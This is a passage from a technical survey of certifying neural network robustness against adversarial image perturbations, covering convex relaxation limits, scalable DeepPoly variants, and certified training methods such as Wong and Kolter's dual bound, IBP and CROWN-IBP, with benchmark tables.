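| standard | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| certified | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

On the adversarially trained network, LP-ALL, which makes the best possible use of the triangles, proved about ten percentage points more images robust than the fast method. The exact solver proved at least 27 points more than LP-ALL, even though it ran out of time on some images. Most of the fast method's shortfall therefore came from the triangles themselves. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it matters even with only 200 ReLUs. With certified training, LP-ALL was less than three points below the exact result.

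A second experiment measured the largest provable radius for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, PGD found adversarial examples only at 1.5 to 5 times the radius that LP-ALL could prove. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. The sample was small because LP-ALL needed too much computation to run on many more images.

Salman and colleagues do not see the barrier as a problem for every purpose, because training methods such as interval bound propagation can still produce networks for which loose bounds are accurate enough.

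### Constraints on several neurons

The triangles give a loose upper bound on the function g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs have an input of 1 and should output 1. But each triangle has to cover inputs from −2 to 2, so at an input of 1 it allows outputs up to 1.5, and the linear program can reach g = 3. DeepPoly's bound of 3 is therefore the best that separate triangles allow, and no choice of slopes will bring it closer to the true maximum of 2.

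The missing fact is that the two inputs can't both be large, because they add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If both are positive, the outputs also add up to 2x₁. Otherwise, at least one ReLU outputs zero and the other outputs at most 2. The two outputs therefore always add up to at most 2. This constraint is linear, but it involves both ReLUs, so no analysis of one ReLU at a time can find it.

kPoly, which builds on DeepPoly, finds such constraints automatically for groups of k ReLUs. It takes what is known about the group's inputs, works out the possible outputs for each combination of modes, and encloses all the results in one convex shape. A group can have 2ᵏ combinations, so k has to be small. In effect, kPoly splits cases as a solver does, but only within a group, and then merges them again as AI² does. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*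 gives results for a fully connected network with nine layers of 200 neurons, where this approach certified 506 regions and RefineZono, an earlier verifier that relaxes ReLUs one at a time, certified 316. PRIMA, a successor from 2021, made the convex shapes cheaper to approximate and extended the method to other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh.

A verifier can also get past the barrier while still relaxing one ReLU at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, instead of first reducing that sum to an interval. In the example, this gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, since x₁ is at most 1. Adding the two bounds gives g ≤ 2, the exact answer. On a set of benchmark networks, a fast verifier based on this idea did better than the strongest method that the barrier permits.

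*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint constraints are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, and calls this a universal convex barrier. They become complete if one adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network or divides the input set into suitable convex pieces. Single-neuron relaxations can't benefit from the extra ReLUs, and they need more convex pieces than joint constraints do.

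### From thousands of neurons to millions

GPUPoly made DeepPoly's analysis faster without making it tighter. It runs on graphics processors, which suit DeepPoly because the bounds of neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another. Urban and Miné report speeds up to 170 times those of DeepPoly, on networks with up to 967,000 neurons. GPUPoly also runs interval analysis first and uses the slower backsubstitution only where intervals aren't enough. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describes the system as equally precise and much faster on most networks, though notably not on those trained with projected gradient descent. A likely reason is that intervals can rarely show that ReLUs in these networks are stable, so running interval analysis first saves little time.

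The largest analyses are now more than ten times that size. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepPoly on the image classifiers ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. None of the other DeepPoly implementations they tried finished analyzing either network, and the largest network any of them could handle had about 968,000 neurons.

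Their system, Scepter, saves time by doing the parts of backsubstitution that depend only on the network's architecture once. These parts make up much of the work, because the connections between neurons and the positions of zeros in the coefficient tables are the same for every image and every set of weights. Scepter then generates a program for that architecture that only has to do the arithmetic. It was on average 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly, and in exact arithmetic it computes the same bounds as the general method. The speed also makes it practical to split an input set into many small pieces. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, Scepter proved 68 properties on which another implementation of DeepPoly ran out of time.

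An analysis can finish without proving the property, because its bounds may still be too loose. Scepter removes a limit on time and memory, but its version of DeepPoly is subject to the same convex relaxation barrier as the original.

### Generating the rules automatically

Every new activation function needs its own rule, and a mistake in a rule can make the verifier unsound. Singh and colleagues proved DeepPoly's rules by hand in 2019. Newer tools automate parts of this work. A researcher can write a rule in the ConstraintFlow language as a few equations for a single neuron. Neuton, the system in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), turns the equations into a program that processes whole layers at once. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automates the soundness proofs, using DeepPoly as an example.

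Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, went further and had large language models write the rules. The model receives a description of the activation function and the domain, and examples of correct rules, then proposes several candidates. A checker looks for errors in the code, and a second model tries to repair them. An SMT solver then either proves a candidate sound for all possible bounds or finds a case where it fails. If no candidate is sound, the model generates new ones using a counterexample and a score for how far the best one was from being sound.

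Gu and colleagues demonstrate this on HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. They knew of no published DeepPoly rule for it that was sound for all inputs, but Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, produced one. The solver rejects any rule it can't prove sound, so users don't have to trust the language model.

The solver in this loop is Z3, which solved none of the aircraft queries in 2017. Its task here is much smaller because a rule for one activation function involves only a few variables.

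## The first training methods with a proof, 2017 to 2018

AI², CROWN and DeepPoly try to prove a property of a network that is already trained. If they fail, the user learns little about how to improve the network. Certified training instead looks for weights that make a proof possible. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, compare this with ordinary programming, where no tool can verify every program but people can write programs that a tool can verify.

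### An upper bound in place of an attack

Certified training starts from the min-max objective of adversarial training, which for images xᵢ with labels yᵢ is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over Δ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + Δ), yᵢ),

where L is the loss and Δ may change every pixel by up to ε. Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the point where an attack ends. Certified training replaces it with an upper bound that holds for the whole box around the image. For every image,

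loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified bound.

Raghunathan and colleagues explain why it matters whether training underestimates or overestimates the worst-case loss. An attack that misses the worst point underestimates it, so training may favour weights that merely defeat the attack. When a certified bound is loose, it overestimates the loss, so training tends to avoid weights that make the bound loose. A low certified bound also guarantees that the worst-case loss is low.

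The bound has to be fast to compute, because training uses it for every image on every pass through the data. It also has to be differentiable, because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the bound. The exact solvers of 2017 were far too slow, since they could take hours for a single input.

### Wong and Kolter's linear bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclosed each unstable ReLU in the triangle that Ehlers had used in a solver. A linear program can then compute the smallest lead of the correct class over a rival class, which must be positive for a proof. Solving these programs during training would take too long, because each MNIST image needs nine, one per rival class, and each program has as many variables as the network has neurons.

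Wong and Kolter avoided this by using the dual of the linear program. For example, suppose the goal is to minimize x + y, where x and y are at least zero, x + 2y ≥ 4 and 2x + y ≥ 4. Halving the first constraint gives x/2 + y ≥ 2, so x + y is at least 2. Adding a third of each constraint gives x + y ≥ 8/3, which is the exact minimum. The dual problem is to find the constraint multipliers that give the best bound. Multipliers that satisfy the dual's own constraints are called feasible. Any feasible choice gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a looser one, so the dual doesn't have to be solved exactly.

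For a neural network, a single pass from the output back to the input produces feasible multipliers. It closely resembles backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in training. Backpropagation multiplies by the weights of each layer in reverse order, and at each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the ReLU is active and by 0 if it is not. Wong and Kolter's pass does the same for stable ReLUs. At an unstable ReLU with an input between l and u, it multiplies by a number between 0 and 1:

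- If a larger output from the ReLU would reduce the lead, the number is u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side.
- If a larger output would increase the lead, any number α from 0 to 1 is feasible. Wong and Kolter chose u/(u − l) here too, which makes the whole pass linear.

Liu and colleagues show that this choice gives the same result as enclosing each ReLU between two parallel lines.

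When the pass reaches the input, it has assigned a weight νⱼ to each pixel. The lower bound on the lead is

constants + Σⱼ νⱼxⱼ − ε Σⱼ |νⱼ|.

The same calculation gives a lower bound for the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 0.5]. The pass reaches both ReLUs with a weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by 1/3 at the first and 2/3 at the second. The hidden weights are 1 and −1, so the input's weight is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The interval has centre −0.25 and radius 0.75, so the bound is 1/12 − 1/4 = −1/6, the same as DeepZ's.

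To train a network, Wong and Kolter compute this bound for every rival class and use the results in place of the network's scores in the ordinary loss function. Standard deep learning software can minimise the resulting loss, which they prove is never below the worst-case loss.

The same kind of pass computes l and u, one layer at a time, and this step takes most of the computation. It requires one pass for every input value and another for every unstable ReLU, so in the worst case the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

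### A certified network for MNIST

Wong and Kolter's MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, with about 4,800 hidden units overall. At ε = 0.1, it had a standard accuracy of 98.20%, a certified accuracy of 94.18%, and an accuracy of 95.89% under a PGD attack, so its true robust accuracy was between 94.18% and 95.89%. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a standard accuracy of 98.93% but only 18.32% under PGD, and the method could not certify any images.

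Training took five hours on one graphics processor and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Some runs failed to converge when they started at the full radius, ε = 0.1. Starting at ε = 0.05 and raising it to 0.1 over the first half of training solved this.

Certified training left few unstable ReLUs, which makes the bound tighter and reduces the computation it requires. In the last hidden layer, about 90% of the ReLUs were inactive over the whole box around an image. Many weights in the convolutional filters were also close to zero, and some filters were entirely zero.

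Urban and Miné cite a later comparison with an exact solver, which found that the radius Wong and Kolter's method could prove was significantly smaller than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, even for small networks. The gap grew with network size.

The method can also screen new images whose correct label is unknown. If it proves that every image within ε of the new one receives the same label, then the new image cannot be a misclassified copy, altered by at most ε, of an image the network classifies correctly. The check flags every adversarial example within that radius, but it also flags some harmless images.

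### A semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the effect of a perturbation through the network's gradient. Let f be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that an attack succeeds if it makes f positive. If each pixel changes by at most ε, then

f(x + Δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · max over the box of Σⱼ |∂f/∂xⱼ|.

The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at x. A defence can defeat it by making f curve sharply near the training images, so that the gradient there is a poor guide to how f behaves in the rest of the box. Taking the largest gradient anywhere in the box prevents this.

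In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the weights and on the slope of each hidden unit, which for a ReLU is 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let every slope take any value from 0 to 1, even if no input produces that combination. For the earlier example network, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the gradient is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two slopes, so its absolute value is at most 1. Since f(0) = 0, f is at most 1 on [−1, 1], which is the exact maximum.

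For larger networks, finding the largest gradient is hard because it involves products of unknowns. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Goemans and Williamson had published an efficient approximation for MAXCUT in 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues adapted it. They replaced each product yᵢyⱼ with the entry Pᵢⱼ of a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. Every permitted choice of the unknowns gives such a matrix, but some of these matrices don't correspond to any permitted choice, so the maximum over all of them is an upper bound on the true maximum. Finding this bound is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve.

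The semidefinite program depends on the weights but not on the image. With ten classes, 45 programs, one for each pair of classes, cover all the images. But the bound ignores which ReLUs are stable around a particular image. Solving the programs exactly took about eight hours for one network, which is too slow for training. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore used the dual, where any choice of variables again gives a valid bound and most of the computation is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. They trained the dual variables together with the network's weights.

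Their MNIST network had a single hidden layer of 500 units. It reached a standard accuracy of 95.8% and, at ε = 0.1, a certified accuracy of 65%, far below Wong and Kolter's 94.18%. Much of the difference came from the architecture, since the semidefinite method could not handle deeper networks. To compare the bounds more fairly, Wong and Kolter supplied a network with the same single hidden layer, trained with their linear bound.

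| Bound used in training | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by semidefinite bound | Certified by linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Linear | 78% | 7% | 74% |

Both networks resisted most attacks, but each bound worked well on the network trained with it and almost failed on the other. Certified training had therefore fitted each network to a particular verifier rather than making it easy to verify in general.

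Later in 2018, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a semidefinite bound for ReLU networks of any depth. The bound gave meaningful guarantees on three networks that had been trained without it. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proved that the bound is exact for networks with one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually too loose for networks with several.

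### Learning the dual variables

In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018), Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues trained a second neural network to choose the dual variables. It takes the first network's activations and the correct label, and predicts values that should give a tight bound. Even a bad prediction gives a valid bound, because the variables in this version of the dual are unconstrained. Approximate predictions like these could not normally be used in a proof.

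The two networks train together, one to classify images and the other to tighten the bound. With an architecture comparable to Wong and Kolter's and a slightly faster graphics processor, this method matched their MNIST result in six minutes and reached its own best result in 20.

| Training on MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Standard | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues, one hidden layer | 95.8% | about 85% | 65% |
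| Wong and Kolter | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | 98.80% | 97.13% | 95.56% |

Dvijotham and colleagues also tried replacing the second network with one that always outputs zero, which reduces the method to passing simple intervals through the layers. When networks were trained with these intervals, they worked almost as well as the learned variables. With only the certified loss in the objective, certified accuracy on MNIST was 95.00% with intervals and 95.56% with the best learned variables. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, it was 27.79% and 29.21%. Wong and Kolter had earlier dismissed such intervals after testing them on a network with random weights, where an output that lay between 1.81 and 1.85 received bounds of −11.68 and 13.47. Interval bound propagation later used these intervals for training.

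### Random projections and CIFAR-10

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, removed the quadratic running time of Wong and Kolter's method. The slow part was the sum Σⱼ |νⱼ|, which requires computing each νⱼ separately. They estimate the sum from random combinations instead. They draw a random number Cⱼ for each input from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, and compute Σⱼ νⱼCⱼ in a single pass. The median of this result's absolute value is exactly Σⱼ |νⱼ|. For example, if the weights are 3 and −4, the median of |3C₁ − 4C₂| is 7. Repeating this with 50 sets of random numbers and taking the median gives a good estimate, and the number of passes no longer grows with the size of the network.

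The estimate can be too low, so it does not prove anything. Wong and colleagues therefore use it only in training and compute the exact bound when they test the finished network. Computing the exact bound takes less memory in testing than in training because the computer doesn't have to store gradients. On the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the approximation lowered certified accuracy only slightly, from 95.52% with exact training to 95.01% with random projections.

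They also extended the method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Their largest residual network had 107,496 hidden units, and training it took 28 minutes per pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, or about 28 hours for all 60 passes.

To raise certified accuracy further, Wong and colleagues trained cascades of networks. The second network trains only on images that the first can't certify, the third on those that neither of the first two can certify, and so on. For a new image, the cascade uses the label from the first network that can certify it.

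| CIFAR-10 network | Hidden units | ε | Standard | Certified | Certified, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 2/255 | 61.09% | 47.25% | 60.65% |
| Large | 62,464 | 2/255 | 68.72% | 53.41% | 61.16% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% | 63.59% |
| Small | 6,244 | 8/255 | 27.76% | 20.75% | 28.29% |
| Large | 62,464 | 8/255 | 19.44% | 16.57% | 20.76% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 28.67% | 21.78% | 29.05% |

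Wong and colleagues report that the previous best certified accuracy at radius 2/255 was 20%, which even the small network more than doubled. Using a larger network helped much less than the method did. The residual network had 17 times as many hidden units as the small one, but its certified accuracy was less than seven points higher at 2/255 and about one point higher at 8/255. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on Σⱼ |νⱼ|, which pushes so many weights to zero that much of the network's capacity goes unused. At a radius of 0.03, close to 8/255, Dvijotham and colleagues certified 26.67% of slightly cropped images with a much smaller network, whose standard accuracy was 48.64%.

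The figures for cascades are less reliable than those for single networks, because a proof for one network in a cascade does not cover the whole cascade. Suppose the first network certifies an image as a cat. It will label every altered image within ε a cat too, but it may not be able to certify those images, because the box around each of them extends beyond the original box. The cascade would pass any image the first network can't certify to the second network, which might certify it as a dog.

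### Certified training began before AI² appeared

Judging by the dates, certified training did not come after abstract interpretation, though the usual history places it there. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), for example, describe Reluplex first and AI² second in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, and write that the benefits of certified training became clear as verifiers reached larger networks.

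| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Wong and Kolter post their linear bound |
| January 2018 | Raghunathan and colleagues post their semidefinite bound |
| May 2018 | Gehr and colleagues present AI² at a security conference |
| May 2018 | Dvijotham and colleagues post their learned dual variables |
| May 2018 | Wong and colleagues post their random projections |

Raghunathan and colleagues say that the first version of their paper appeared shortly before Wong and Kolter's. Both groups therefore had working methods about half a year before AI² was presented. Both used convex optimisation to compute their bounds. Wong and Kolter drew on Ehlers's solver, while Raghunathan and colleagues drew on an approximation for a graph problem.

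By May 2018 Wong and colleagues had also applied certified training to a residual network about twice the size of the largest in the AI² experiments, which had 53,000 neurons. They had trained the network to suit the verifier they used, whereas AI² analysed networks trained without regard to verification, so the difference in size doesn't show that Wong and colleagues' verifier was stronger.

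## DiffAI and interval bound propagation: training with simple bounds, 2018 to 2019

The first certified training methods took their bounds from convex optimisation. In July 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, from the group behind AI², presented DiffAI, which takes its bounds from abstract interpretation. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* showed that abstract interpretation can guide training as well as check the trained network. A few months later, a team at DeepMind got better results on most benchmarks with the simplest abstract domain, the box.

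### Turning the analyser into a loss

Analysing a network with boxes takes only additions, multiplications and ReLUs, the same operations the network itself performs. Deep learning software can therefore differentiate the resulting bounds with respect to every weight, as it does an ordinary loss. DiffAI runs the analyser on the box around each training image, converts the output shape into a loss that falls as the analyser gets closer to a proof, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Unlike AI², which analyses networks with fixed weights, DiffAI can change the weights to make the network easier to verify with the shapes it uses.

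DiffAI includes several domains that trade precision against speed. One of them, the hybrid zonotope, describes the value of each neuron as

v = c + bβ + a₁e₁ + … + aₘeₘ,

where c is a centre and every β and e can take any value in [−1, 1]. Neurons share the e terms, as in an ordinary zonotope, but each neuron has a β of its own. With no shared terms the shape is a box. More shared terms make the analysis more precise and slower.

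Training with boxes, in particular, scaled to much larger networks than the semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues. DiffAI was also used to train the largest networks in the tests of DeepZ and DeepPoly.

### The rules of interval bound propagation

The DeepMind team, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained with boxes alone. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron through the network. At each layer it converts them into a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. For a layer with weights W and constants b,

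new centre = Wμ + b
new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. The new bounds are the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius.

Suppose a neuron computes 2s − 3t, with s between 1 and 2 and t between 0 and 0.5. Its output interval has centre 2·1.5 − 3·0.25 = 2.25 and radius 2·0.5 + 3·0.25 = 1.75, so its value lies between 0.5 and 4. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both bounds.

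This form needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four, and the whole analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training images on a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds. Wong and colleagues' method took two minutes, even with random projections.

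At the last layer, IBP bounds the difference between two scores instead of bounding each score separately, because a proof of robustness depends only on the difference. Suppose the last hidden neuron h lies between 1 and 2, the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h. Separate bounds put the correct score at 3 or more and the rival at 4 or less, so they don't show which is higher. Subtracting first gives 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1, so the correct class always scores higher. DeepPoly subtracts the scores for the same reason, but then traces the difference back to the input, whereas IBP goes back only one layer.

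### Worst-case scores and a gradual start

IBP computes the loss from worst-case scores, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. Suppose a network scores an image 3 for cat (the correct label), 0.75 for dog and 0 for truck. Over the whole box around the image, the bounds are 2 to 4 for cat, 0 to 1.5 for dog and −1 to 1 for truck. The worst-case scores are then 2, 1.5 and 1. Cat still has the highest score, which proves that the network classifies every input in the box as cat, even though there may be no single input that produces all three worst-case scores.

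IBP passes these scores to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, which depends on the network's confidence in the correct label. In the example, the confidence in "cat" is 87% for the original image and 51% for the worst-case scores. Although the proof has succeeded, the loss can still fall, so training continues to widen the margin.

The full training loss mixes the two sets of scores:

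L = κ · ℓ(scores, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores, y),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y is the correct label and κ is a number between 0 and 1. Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and κ falls gradually to ½. The radius ε starts at zero, where the box is a single point and the two sets of scores are identical, and rises slowly to its final value. That value can exceed the radius used in testing. The MNIST networks that Gowal and colleagues tested at ε = 0.3, for example, had trained at 0.4.

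Gowal and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time. The gradual increase of ε was necessary. Cross-entropy gave higher certified accuracy than a hinge loss, the type DiffAI had used, and subtracting the scores before the last layer gave a small but consistent gain. They used the same bounds as DiffAI's box domain, so the improvement over DiffAI came from the training method.

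### What training does to the example network

The small network from the earlier sections shows how training can make a property provable. Give its two ReLUs adjustable output weights:

f(x) = w₁ReLU(x) + w₂ReLU(−x),

with w₁ and w₂ at least zero and x in [−1, 1]. For positive x the output is w₁x, and for negative x it is −w₂x, so the true maximum is the larger of w₁ and w₂.

IBP starts with a centre of 0 and a radius of 1. Both hidden neurons get the bounds −1 and 1, which the ReLUs change to 0 and 1, so the centre and radius are both ½. The output's centre and radius are then both (w₁ + w₂)/2, which makes its upper bound w₁ + w₂. When both weights are 1, the network computes |x| as before, and the upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove that f(x) is at most 1.5.

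Gradient descent can then reduce the bound. The bound's derivative with respect to each weight is 1, so every step lowers both weights equally. When they reach 0.75, the bound is 1.5 and the proof succeeds. But the network now computes 0.75|x|, so it outputs 0.75 instead of 1 at x = 1. The original network already satisfied the property, and zonotopes can prove this without changing the weights. Training reduced accuracy only because the box bound was too loose.

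The mixed loss doesn't prevent this by itself. Suppose the ordinary part of the loss is the average squared error at x = −1 and x = 1, and the other part is how far the bound exceeds 1.5. For any κ up to 0.8, including the ½ that Gowal and colleagues used, the loss is lowest when both weights are 0.75. With κ = 0.9, the best weights are about 0.89, which brings the network closer to |x|, but the bound rises to 1.78, so the proof fails.

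In this example the box remains twice as wide as the true range, because training shrinks both by the same factor. In larger networks, training can also make the boxes fit more closely. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on 13 random points in the plane and compared its true outputs around one point with the box that IBP computed. The box was very loose at first and became tighter during training.

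### CROWN-IBP

IBP training can fail because intervals are extremely loose on a network with random weights, as Wong and Kolter had found, so a loss computed from them is at first a poor guide to better weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that training on the IBP loss alone often diverges, and that even the gradual schedule is sensitive to its settings.

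CROWN-IBP uses a tighter bound than IBP early in training. It first runs IBP forwards to get bounds for every hidden neuron. It then works backwards from the differences between the final scores to the input, substituting CROWN's upper and lower lines, which it places using the IBP bounds. CROWN itself repeats this backward pass for every hidden neuron, which makes it too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP does so only for the outputs, so with ten classes the backward pass takes about ten times as much computation as running the network once.

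For each rival class, both methods give a lower bound on the lead of the correct class. CROWN-IBP trains on a weighted average of the two,

(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound,

which is itself a valid lower bound. In most of the experiments β started at 1 and fell to 0 while ε rose, so training began with the tighter bound and finished with plain intervals.

The example network shows why the change of bound helps. CROWN's upper lines for the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their weighted sum has a maximum of max(w₁, w₂), which is the network's true maximum. If both weights equal w, the averaged upper bound is (2 − β)w. While β is at least ½, w can stay at 1 without the bound exceeding 1.5. As β falls from ½ to 0, the largest weight that meets this limit falls smoothly from 1 to 0.75. Training ends at the same weights as with IBP, but the early steps no longer push the network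 away from |x|.

Zhang and colleagues tested training stability on 18 small and medium architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10, increasing ε at several speeds. They compared the best, median and worst networks. When the training objective left out the ordinary loss and ε increased quickly, IBP failed to converge on some architectures. Under the other settings, CROWN-IBP consistently did better than IBP.

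### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues' largest network for these images had about 230,000 hidden units, and Zhang and colleagues used the same architecture. The table gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy. The certified figures come from fast bounds of the kind used in training, not from an exact solver.

| Images and radius | DiffAI | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
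| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.0%, 96.6% | 98.94%, 97.08% | 98.83%, 97.76% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.2%, 88.8% | 98.34%, 91.79% | 98.18%, 92.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.0%, 52.2% | 70.16%, 44.12% | 71.52%, 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.2%, 27.2% | 49.49%, 31.56% | 45.98%, 33.06% |

The DiffAI results at the two larger radii are from 2019. By then its developers had added IBP's training improvements, and they used a network modelled on DeepMind's. The other two DiffAI results are from 2018.

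The biggest advance was on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where Wong and colleagues' method had certified 56.9% of images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP did worse than DiffAI. An exact solver raised IBP's certified accuracy from 44.12% to 50.02%, still below the 53.89% that Wong and colleagues had reached with a single residual network. CROWN-IBP matched that network's certified accuracy and had a higher standard accuracy. For this radius, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training, so it never switched to plain intervals. They also certified 23.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, the first certified accuracy reported at that radius.

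Gowal and colleagues told Zhang and colleagues that the network behind IBP's figure at 8/255 had also trained on adversarial examples found by PGD. Without those examples, interval bounds certified only 26.48%. Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture with IBP and got 29.19% at best, so CROWN-IBP's gain at this radius is closer to four points than to one and a half.

Both methods have many settings, and the published results understated how well the methods could perform. Kaulen and colleagues searched the settings automatically, with 300 trials for each method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they found CROWN-IBP networks whose standard accuracy was almost six points above the best in the literature. IBP improved when training spent longer on the ordinary loss, with larger values of κ and a slower increase of ε. At 8/255, both methods still gave some of the best combinations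 of standard and certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has been marginal since IBP appeared.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues used the test images to choose the settings, as much of the field does. When they used a separate set of images to choose the settings, every method did worse on the test set.

### One verifier, several kinds of training

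To find out how much training matters, Gowal and colleagues ran the same exact solver on networks trained in four ways. They tried three architectures for each kind of training, except that they couldn't scale the method of Wong and colleagues to the largest one. They gave the solver ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they used a linear relaxation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as not robust.

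| Images and radius | Training | Standard | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 99.35% | 72.28% | no useful result |
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 99.41% | 98.66% | no useful result |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and colleagues | 98.92% | 97.11% | 96.99% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 83.34% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 79.67% | 24.05% | no useful result |
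| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wong and colleagues | 28.97% | 21.86% | 20.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network resisted attacks slightly better than the IBP network, but the solver could prove almost nothing about the adversarially trained one. Melis and colleagues found the same pattern. Gowal and colleagues also show an image of an eight for which PGD found no successful attack at ε = 0.1, even with 200 steps and ten random starts. An exhaustive search of the same box found an altered image that the network labelled a two.

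In this comparison, IBP also beat an adversarially trained network under attack on CIFAR-10, but that network was weak. The best published adversarially trained network did better than IBP, with an accuracy of 47.0% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 39.9% for the large IBP network.

Gu and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with a fast analyser. On MNIST at ε = 0.005, it proved 90% of the properties for an ordinary network, 94% for an adversarially trained one and all of them for a DiffAI-trained one. The training method makes little difference at such a small radius. On CIFAR-10, the analyser proved 1.4% of the properties after adversarial training and 96.2% after DiffAI. They give the CIFAR-10 radius as 0.8, which is too large to refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, so these percentages can't be compared with the certified accuracies at 2/255 or 8/255. The gap between the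 two training methods is still very large.

To compare verifiers while keeping the training the same, Zhang and colleagues trained small four-layer networks with IBP and measured how many images each of three methods could certify.

| Images and radius | Boxes | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.17% | 92.95% | 91.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.32% | 34.74% | 2.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 41.25% | 39.17% | 37.06% |
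| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.66% | 17.32% | 8.56% |

Wong and Kolter's bound and CROWN are usually much tighter than boxes, but on IBP-trained networks they proved less robustness, and far less at large radii. This can happen because neither is always tighter than boxes. Wong and Kolter's parallel lines allow a ReLU to output negative numbers, which boxes rule out, and CROWN's lower line can do the same. IBP training reduces the error of the box bound but not the errors of the other two. Raghunathan and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch between their semidefinite bound and the linear one.

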